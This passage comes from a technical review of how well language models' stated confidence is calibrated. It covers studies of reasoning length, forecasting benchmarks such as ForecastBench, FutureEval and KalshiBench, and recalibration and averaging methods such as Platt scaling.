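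Mei and colleagues also added a second round of reasoning, in which a fresh copy of the model read the first copy's reasoning and gave its own confidence in the answer. On three harder sets of questions, a neutral prompt raised the average ECE slightly, while a prompt to look for flaws lowered it, especially on SimpleQA. The instruction to look for flaws probably caused this difference, because both prompts moved the answer into the user's part of the conversation, which can lower confidence by itself, as described earlier. The second round improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident and nearly doubled the share of its answers with a confidence of 90% to 95%.

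In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report larger increases in overconfidence. They took 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors attach labels such as "medium confidence" to their claims. They hid each label and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess it, with reasoning budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. To average the labels, they counted "low" as 0 and "very high" as 3. Gemini's average guess was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. They repeated the test with the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classifications of substances and other exposures, which are based on the strength of the evidence that each causes cancer. In that test, the overestimate grew from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

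Gemini was guessing how confident experts were, not stating how likely it was that a claim was true or that its own guess was right, so these percentages don't measure calibration as the other studies define it. Nobody compared the labels with outcomes. If Gemini guessed "high confidence" for a true claim that the experts had labelled "medium", the study counted this as overconfidence.

Both peaks in overconfidence come from budgets of less than 2% of the maximum, so the figures also don't show that overconfidence keeps growing with reasoning length. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Each of these figures has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so some of the variation could be chance. The dip may also have occurred because a tight limit cut the reasoning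 off before it reached a conclusion.

Lacombe and colleagues suggest that models need better information more than longer reasoning, because web search raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. But the published reports print the correct label at the end of each sentence, so a search could find the answer. Hobor and colleagues tested models on statistics that the researchers had calculated themselves and that no source gave in that form. Allowing web search made the models' estimates less accurate overall.

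The main experiment by Hobor and colleagues, published in April 2026, is the test of 95% intervals described earlier. It includes the newest models in any study discussed here, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine reasoning models at up to three levels of effort. Across the nine, more effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but had no statistically significant effect on how often they contained the true value. Two models that don't reason before answering were about as overconfident as the rest. According to the researchers, *OpenEstimate*, the earlier test of whole distributions, also found that reasoning effort made little difference.

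The models differed in ways that the averages don't show. GPT-5.2's median error was 71% of the true value at low effort, 39% at medium and 37% at high, so some reasoning clearly helped it. Other models' median errors rose with effort, but mainly because they answered more of the questions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually used up its limit of 2,000 tokens before giving an answer, so it answered only 11% of the questions, with a median error of 6%. At high effort it answered all of them, with a median error of 24%. Gemini 3 Pro's error likewise rose from 16% to 21% as the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to 100%. The questions that the models answered at low effort were probably easier, so a fair comparison would include only questions that a model answered at every level.

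### Longer reasoning on harder questions

When researchers don't control the length of reasoning, a model tends to write more on harder questions, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right after 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 40% of hard questions right after 10,000, but would get only 20% of the hard questions right if stopped at 1,000. The extra reasoning doubles its accuracy on hard questions, but comparing its short and long answers would show accuracy falling from 90% to 40% as reasoning gets longer.

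The same problem affects calibration. If this model states 85% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, it is 5 points underconfident after short reasoning and 30 points overconfident after long reasoning. This is the hard-easy effect described earlier, and it would appear even if longer reasoning did not affect confidence.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined this natural variation on about 1,700 science questions. When the models reasoned for longer, they were right less often and stated lower confidence. Up to about 10,000 tokens, the ECE showed no clear trend, so confidence must have fallen by about as much as accuracy. Beyond that, the ECE rose modestly for the smaller models (14 or 32 billion parameters) but stayed low for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, probably because its confidence dropped more sharply.

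This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use stated probabilities, since the models lowered their confidence on questions they found hard. But it doesn't show what would happen if a user forced a model to reason for longer on a given question. The rise beyond 10,000 tokens has the same limitation. Very long reasoning may cause overconfidence, or small models may be most overconfident anyway on the questions that lead them to reason for that long.

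### Models trained to reason at length

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built from the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia questions and four of mathematics and other exam questions. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC. In the other three, only its AUROC was worse. The published tables give identical results for QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a copying error. Without these two reasoning models, the rest did better on all three measures in 21 of 24 comparisons.

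Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On NonambigQA, one of the trivia sets, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and the ordinary GLM-4 got 64%, but GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246). By the formula above, its mean confidence must have been about 11 points lower. Its AUROC was also higher (0.721 against 0.643).

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage on problems with many correct solutions. One task was to find every subset of a list of numbers that adds up to a target. For example, five subsets of the list 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45, 48 add up to 62, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38. The other task was to list every possible timetable for a set of courses. A model gave its solutions and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this rating with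 the percentage of all solutions the model had found, so a model that found two of the five subsets should have given a rating of 40.

On the timetables, three models that reasoned briefly had ECEs above 0.78. Their counterparts that reasoned at length had ECEs at least 0.18 lower. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest ECE, below 0.10, while the two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, still had ECEs above 0.56. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning models at several points. When interrupted later, the models had found more solutions and were less confident.

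Part of the overconfidence in this study may come from an ambiguous question. The prompt asked only for the model's confidence "in the proposed answer", which a model could take to mean the chance that the solutions it listed are valid. On the subset problems, Qwen3-8B found 21% of the solutions even with long reasoning, and its ECE was 0.68. If nearly all its errors were overestimates, its mean confidence was about 90%, far above the share of solutions it found but close to the 86% of its listed solutions that were valid. On the timetables, its confidence was about 87% and only 55% of its listed solutions were valid, so it was overconfident under either reading.

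Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the models also differ in their training. Yoon and colleagues therefore tried to change how models reason without retraining them, by giving each of three non-reasoning models three examples of long reasoning written by a reasoning model. On two sets of trivia questions, the ECE fell in all six comparisons, by between 0.02 and 0.21, and the AUROC rose in all six. Accuracy changed by at most 3 points, so most of the improvement came from changes in the models' confidence. For GLM-4, the ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on one set and from 0.338 to 0.126 on the other.

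### What the reasoning contains

To test which parts of the reasoning matter, Yoon and colleagues also stopped models after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned further, while the ordinary models showed no consistent improvement. In one example, the correct answer was the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. The model's confidence rose when its reasoning included the fact that he had created the Council of 500, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when the reasoning ruled Pericles out.

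In another test, they had GPT-4.1 remove particular features from the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1. They then gave the edited reasoning back to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked again for its answer and confidence.

| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
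| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning brought the ECE back to about its level without reasoning. But the AUROC lost only about half its gain on TriviaQA and a sixth on NonambigQA, so the remaining reasoning still helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

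This edit kept only the passages that supported the final answer, leaving the model with a one-sided argument that could reasonably raise anyone's confidence. The result suggests that a model's confidence depends partly on the objections in its reasoning. Asking GPT-4.1 for a second guess, as described earlier, may have improved its calibration in a similar way.

Yoon and colleagues made the models continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" at the end, but the extra text alone did not reliably improve calibration. A model that has already considered the plausible alternatives may have nothing new to add.

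Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for words that go with high or low confidence. Seven models answered 21,500 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers measured confidence mainly as the token probability of the chosen option at the end of the reasoning. They fitted a linear regression to predict this probability from how often each phrase of one to five words occurs.

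The phrases associated with high confidence often didn't sound confident. For one model, they included "options hmm" and "answer wait let", while "perhaps" and "really stuck" were associated with low confidence. Low confidence was also associated with "pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream", which probably identify types of mathematics problems that are hard for the model. So the regression seems not to separate the effect of wording from the effect of difficulty, and comparisons of natural reasoning length have much the same problem.

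To test for a causal effect, the researchers told each model to avoid five of the phrases that went with high confidence. The ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the seventh. But it also fell in five of the seven when the models were told to use such phrases. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using more of them should have raised the ECE. Accuracy also changed. Qwen2.5's rose from 27% to 50% when it avoided the phrases, so a lower ECE doesn't always mean that confidence fell. The experiment shows that instructions about wording can change calibration, but it is weak evidence that these particular phrases inflate confidence.

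Ozaki and colleagues found no consistent relation between reasoning length and confidence, even though both instructions changed the length considerably. But Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence. They used stated confidence, whereas a token probability at the end of the reasoning may be close to 1 whenever the model has settled on an option, however long that took. This difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because Ozaki and colleagues also found a weak relation when models rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

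### Opposite results with the same models

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated on factual questions, but Zeng and colleagues found that small reasoning models were often worse calibrated. Both studies compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, so the choice of models can't explain why their findings differ. The table shows the results for this pair, with those from Yoon and colleagues in the first two rows and those from Zeng and colleagues in the rest.

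| Questions | Correct, ordinary | Correct, reasoning | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia | 72% | 73% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA: trivia | 52% | 49% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| AIME: competition mathematics | 10% | 66% | 0.752 | 0.240 |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 39% | 63% | 0.411 | 0.217 |
| FreshQA: facts, some recent | 35% | 36% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
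| SimpleQA: difficult facts | 5% | 7% | 0.623 | 0.702 |

On mathematics and science, reasoning greatly increased accuracy, and the ECE fell. On the trivia sets, accuracy hardly changed, but the reasoning model was less confident. On the two sets where its accuracy was lowest, it was more overconfident than the ordinary model. Mei and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning effort raised the ECE on SimpleQA.

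One reason for the high ECE on SimpleQA is that this reasoning model rarely states a confidence below 55%, at least on trivia. Such a model can be well calibrated when it gets 73% of the questions right, but not when it gets 7% right. It also attempts questions it should decline. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, it declined only 76 questions, while the ordinary model declined 2,492. Zeng and colleagues left declined questions out of the ECE, which favours the ordinary model. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, but the reasoning model's ECE was still higher, at 0.640 against 0.591, which means it was about 5 points more confident.

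The two studies also asked for confidence in different ways. Yoon and colleagues told the models to reason about their confidence and then choose one of ten labelled ranges, such as "almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The figures from Zeng and colleagues come from a prompt that asked only for a percentage. Removing the passage about confidence made little difference in the editing experiment, so the difficulty of the questions probably matters more than the prompt. However, nobody has tested both prompts on the same questions.

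Larger models may avoid the problem. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.324, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. R1 got 30% of its answers correct, and V3 got 21%. By the formula above, R1's higher accuracy accounts for about 8 points of the 19-point difference in ECE, and its lower confidence accounts for the rest.

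## Forecasts of real events

A model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, so some researchers collect forecasts and wait for the outcomes. Others ask models about events that happened after their training data ended. This is faster, but the researchers must know when the training data ended and keep the models from searching the web.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

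ForecastBench is a running test of AI forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks, it holds a round of 500 yes/no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from published data, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen a year from now. The rest are "market questions" from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants answer different questions, so the organizers adjust each Brier score for difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in autumn 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people selected for their forecasting skill.

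In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably closed this gap. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

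The organizers caution that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. They add that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim more strongly. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are essential to their method. It also argues that many market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered from databases without judgment about unusual events. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know where the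 dataset questions come from and can tune their systems accordingly.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent price in the prompt for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the benchmark's public data to estimate how much the prices matter. Scores here are on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, and three quarters of leaderboard entries did no better.

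Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. This is a harder standard than copying the price in the prompts, which was ten days older. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the older prices, came closest to beating the newer price. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

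The July announcement compares only scores, and forecasters with equal scores can differ in calibration. Suppose one forecaster gives every event a probability of either 72% or 28%, and the events happen at those rates. Another always says 100% or 0% and is right 80% of the time. Both have a Brier score of about 0.20, but the first has an ECE of zero and the second an ECE of 0.20.

Access to market prices makes a model's calibration still harder to judge. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about one million resolved questions, in which forecasts from four platforms generally matched the frequency of events, with systematic bias in some important areas. A system that stays close to such forecasts will be fairly well calibrated too, but this is weak evidence of how well calibrated it would be on a question that has no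 market.

### Bots against professionals

FutureEval, a competition run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids two of these problems. Ten professional forecasters make new forecasts each season, and Metaculus hides these forecasts from the competing AI systems, or bots. In the summer 2026 season, the professionals' combined forecasts beat those of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100, so a lead of this size on a yes/no question is like giving the actual outcome a probability of 50.13% instead of 50%.

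The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals had won every competition "by a large margin", which did not fit the spring result. The small spring lead does not prove equal skill, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

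A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals in summer, which on yes/no questions means giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability. Team size had a similar effect in spring. The best bot alone was 4.5 points behind the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. Larger teams did worse, with scores levelling off at around 50 bots. Metaculus chose the small teams' members by their results on other questions, so hindsight doesn't explain those teams' advantage.

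Adding weak forecasters to a team can introduce more error than averaging removes. For yes/no questions, Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts. This limits the influence of a few extreme forecasts, but not of a large group of poor ones.

Even good models often make the same errors. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on resolved questions from Polymarket. For events after mid-2025, the squared errors of the four Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75. If the errors themselves were correlated that strongly, averaging four equally good forecasts would reduce the typical error by only 10%, and averaging a thousand by 13%.

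### Calibration without web search

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test that reports calibration directly. Five models without web access answered 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, about events in October and November 2025. The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for the model's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

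The published ECEs range from 0.120 to 0.395, but the higher ones are partly due to the format. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer, so the benchmark scored "no, 95% sure" as a 95% chance of "yes". When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90, its answer was right 72% of the time, but the published calibration table shows only 34%, which is how often the correct answer was "yes". Comparing each model's mean confidence in its answer with its share of correct answers largely avoids this problem.

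| Model | Correct | Mean confidence | Difference | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

All five models were overconfident on average, though Claude's overconfidence was small enough that, with 300 questions, it could be due to chance. The models were also not very accurate, since answering "no" to every question would have been right 60% of the time. In the corrected comparison, GPT-5.2 was about as overconfident as Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. This gives little support to Nel's conclusion, based on GPT-5.2's ECE, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

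Claude seems to have mostly followed the instructions, so its published ECE is more trustworthy. Its average confidence was only slightly too high, but its most extreme probabilities were much too extreme. Of the 36 events it gave a chance below 10%, 19% happened, and of the 20 it gave at least 90%, 70% happened.

The later study by Li and colleagues, published in September 2026, used about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after mid-2025. The models saw only the question. The four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 from giving every question the overall frequency of "yes". For Claude Opus, the researchers split the Brier score into three parts:

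Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how much those frequencies differ between groups of forecasts, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is "yes". Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the Brier score, which was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

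The typical gap between probability and frequency was therefore about √0.012, or 11 percentage points, which is close to Claude's ECE on KalshiBench. Removing this gap would improve the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The larger problem, which recalibration would not fix, was that the model's probabilities did not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

The training data of one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs to January 2026, and about two fifths of the questions meant to be new to it had already resolved by then. This probably made little difference, since Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the other Claude models. Neither study tested the systems that lead ForecastBench, which can search for news and combine several models, so those systems may be better or worse calibrated.

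### Questions with several outcomes

Nearly all of these results concern a single probability for a single event. ForecastBench has used only yes/no questions, although the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles in autumn 2026, such as the value that a stock has a 95% chance of staying below. A round contains 500 questions, but the benchmark scores each one separately, so a system that gives two incompatible events 70% each gets no penalty for the contradiction itself.

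FutureEval also has multiple-choice questions, which need a probability for every option, and numeric questions, which need a whole distribution. In spring 2026, the ten best bots scored 2.5 points below the professionals on yes/no questions, 5.0 points below them on multiple-choice questions and 3.5 points above them on numeric questions. Relative to the professionals, the bots did best on the questions that required the most numbers. But there were only nine multiple-choice and 21 numeric questions, so Metaculus warns against relying on these differences. The differences may also partly reflect which formats the professionals find harder.

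### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election. To estimate how much the election matters, a user needs a probability for each election result. Small errors in these probabilities can change the conclusion. Suppose the correct chance of a crash is 12% if the party wins and 8% if it loses. Estimates of 9% and 11% are each off by only 3 points, but they get the direction of the difference wrong. Estimates of 15% and 11% are also off by 3 points each, but both are too high, so the difference between them is still the correct 4 points.

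By the law of total probability, the two numbers must also be consistent with the model's estimates of the party's chance of winning and the overall chance of a crash.

Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones because each can be scored only if its condition is met. If researchers collect forecasts for 1,000 unlikely conditions, each with a 10% chance of being met, they can score only about 100 of them. If the forecasts are conditional on who wins an election, researchers can observe only what happens under the actual winner.

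There is little evidence on how well AI systems answer conditional forecasting questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They were preparing a new benchmark. Alexander gives no scores or calibration figures, so the size of the earlier gap is unclear.

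A related skill is updating a probability when new evidence arrives. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with guessing games and experiments on fictional proteins. Models generally broke Bayes' rule, but did much better when they could reason at length and run code. In the simpler protein problems, a formula gives the correct answer. With real events such as an election and a stock market crash, a model must first judge how the two are related, and running code can't supply that judgment.

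Even a correct conditional probability may not show what causes what. A weak economy could help a party win and also make a crash more likely, so crashes would be more common after its victories even if its policies had no effect. Alexander describes a possible solution, which is to include the state of the economy and other background conditions in the forecast. But ten yes/no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, whose probabilities average less than 0.1% because they must sum to 1. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

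The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test causal forecasts. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. They can then compare a model's forecasts with what happens both with and without the change, whereas in a real election they could observe only one of the two.

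## Correcting probabilities afterwards by recalibration, averaging and joint adjustment

Most users of a language model can't retrain it, but they can correct its probabilities afterwards by passing each one through a formula, averaging several answers to the same question, or adjusting the answers to related questions together. A correction that improves individual forecasts can make a set of related probabilities less coherent.

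### Formulas for a single probability

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

Here p is the model's probability and p′ the corrected one. If a is above 1, the formula moves probabilities away from 50%, which helps when a model is underconfident. If a is below 1, it moves them towards 50%. The offset b shifts every probability in the same direction, so it can correct probabilities that are generally too high, such as Jev's for rare labels. Researchers usually choose the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on past questions.

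Suppose a is the square root of 3, about 1.73, and b is zero. A probability of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, or a probability of 0.81. The adjustment improves the Brier score only if events that the model rates at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two probabilities. A user would need the outcomes of roughly 270 forecasts near 70% to distinguish a true rate of 70% from 76% with reasonable confidence.

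Temperature scaling corrects a whole list of exclusive options at once:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature T below 1 widens the gaps between the options, and one above 1 narrows them. With two options, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with a = 1/T and no offset.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a curve of a particular shape. It looks for the function m that minimizes

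Σ (yᵢ − m(pᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is 1 if claim i was true and 0 if not, on the condition that m never falls as p rises. Suppose a model rated ten past claims at 60%, ten at 70% and ten at 80%, and that seven, five and nine of them were true. The 70% claims did worse than the 60% claims, so the method pools those two groups, in which 12 of 20 claims were true. It then corrects both 60% and 70% to 60%, and 80% to 90%. With few past claims this flexibility is a weakness. If a model had rated only three claims at 95% and all three were true, the method would correct 95% to 100%.

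None of these methods can make a yes/no forecaster better at ranking events, because they never reverse the order of two probabilities.

### What the formulas do to a set

Suppose a model gives three exclusive options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the log-odds of each by √3 gives 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which sum to only 0.77. The formula lowers every probability below 50% and raises every probability above it, but no option here is above 50%. Correcting probabilities one by one can therefore leave a set that no longer sums to 1, and longer lists are more vulnerable because most of their probabilities are small.

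Temperature scaling with the same strength gives 0.618, 0.255 and 0.126, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. But the result depends on how the user divides up the possibilities. If the user merges the last two options, the model's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and temperature scaling leaves them unchanged. The model gives the first option 50% in both cases, but scaling raises it to 62% only when the other two options are listed separately.

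Asking about an event and its opposite is less of a problem. Without an offset, 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.81 and 0.19, which still sum to 1. An offset would change that sum, because it moves both numbers in the same direction. Scaling can also enlarge existing contradictions. If a model gives an event 0.70 and its opposite 0.60, these become 0.81 and 0.67, and the excess over 1 grows from 0.30 to 0.48. This is because multiplying the log-odds by √3 stretches differences between probabilities in the range from about 24% to 76%, and shrinks them nearer to 0% and 100%.

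Occasionally the formula happens to correct a set of probabilities with an impossible total. Three mutually exclusive options at 0.40 each sum to 1.20, but scaling lowers each to 0.33, for a total of 0.99.

### What averaging removes

Suppose two runs of a model give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average. The mean forecast, 0.75, scores 0.0625. The mean can never score worse than the runs do on average, because for any outcome y,

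average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the mean forecast. The last term measures how much the runs disagree and can't be negative. In the example it is 0.0225, which is exactly the improvement.

The guarantee compares the averaged forecast with a typical run, not the best one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes five runs of a forecasting agent on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. The mean forecast was 57%, for a squared error of 0.32. In one run, the agent ended at 28%, for a squared error of 0.08, after noticing that the site uses static map images, which take years to update, but nobody could have known in advance to trust that run.

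The guarantee also fails if the user averages log-odds instead of probabilities. Suppose two runs give 0.50 and 0.99 and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores average 0.62. Averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.91, which scores 0.83. Even so, Murphy found that log-odds averaging did slightly better on ForecastBench questions. It keeps the result extreme when the runs agree, and it is less affected by runs that crash and default to 50%. If four runs give 95% and a fifth defaults to 50%, averaging probabilities gives 86%, while averaging log-odds gives 91%.

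Averaging removes errors that differ from run to run, but not errors that all the runs share, as the earlier formula for repeated answers showed. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, asked models without web search about 1,614 events from Metaculus and Polymarket. Averaging three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.143 and its ECE only from 0.104 to 0.100. Averaging is guaranteed not to raise the Brier score above the average of the runs' scores, but it can raise the ECE. With Llama 3.1 8B, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.169 to 0.165 but raised the ECE from 0.140 to 0.153.

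An average of calibrated forecasts can itself be miscalibrated. For example, suppose an event has a 50% chance and two forecasters each see a different, independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. If both clues point to "yes", each forecaster says 80%, and so does their average. But the two clues together justify 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. Multiplying the average's log-odds by √3 gives 92%, which is much closer. This is a reason to expect that averages need to be moved away from 50%, at least when the forecasts rest on different information.

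A weaker forecaster can also improve a stronger one, because the two may have different information. Suppose a market gives 0.8 to an event that happens and 0.4 to one that does not, for a Brier score of 0.100. A model gives them 0.5 and 0.1 and scores 0.130. Their averages, 0.65 and 0.25, score 0.0925, better than either. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found a similar improvement on 4,974 resolved questions. The best single language model had a Brier score 25% higher than that of recalibrated forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods, but adding four models' forecasts to these lowered the score by 3.35%. When the models saw the existing forecast before giving their own, the benefit of combining roughly halved, presumably because their answers moved towards it.

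### The gains in AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from a lab at the investment company Bridgewater, describes a system that combines averaging and scaling. OpenAI's o3 researched each question ten times, choosing its own web searches. A supervising model then read the ten lines of reasoning, looked for disagreements, and ran more searches to settle them. If it reported high confidence in a new forecast, that forecast replaced the average of the ten. Finally, the system multiplied the log-odds by √3, a constant taken from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts. The table gives Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024.

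| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten runs, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten runs, scaled by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Median of superforecasters | 0.1110 |

Scaling brought the largest gain and takes almost no computation. On a separate set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, averaging five runs instead of one lowered scores sharply (lower is better), and adding more runs lowered them only modestly further.

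The evidence for the supervisor is weaker. The full system, which includes both the supervisor and scaling, scored 0.1076, the same as scaling the plain average, so the supervisor may not improve on scaling alone. On the prediction-market questions, o3 scored 0.1242 without the supervisor, and the full system scored 0.1258. A similar supervisor that Murphy tried did worse than a simple average.

A supervisor model that only read the ten forecasts and wrote a final one, without new searches, scored 0.1168, worse than the average. One that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues report that models asked to weigh up forecasts tend to give too much importance to outliers.

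They attribute the gain from scaling to hedging. For example, when asked whether a swimmer's 14-year-old world record would survive another month, o3 estimated a better than 99% chance that it would survive any given week, but then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Training models to please human raters may encourage such caution. But scaling by about the same amount (1.72) also gave the most accurate median forecast for the superforecasters, who had no such training. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from correcting for the way averaging can make forecasts too cautious, whether they come from people or models.

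### Why the same scaling later made forecasts worse

A year later, the same lab published the opposite result. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions and found that scaling by √3 worsened its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They also asked GPT-5.1 for the probability of the opposite of each event and measured how far the two probabilities were from summing to 1. Scaling raised the average squared error of these sums by 61%, and the typical error rose from about 22 percentage points to 27. This would be expected if many contradictory pairs were in the middle range, where the formula stretches differences.

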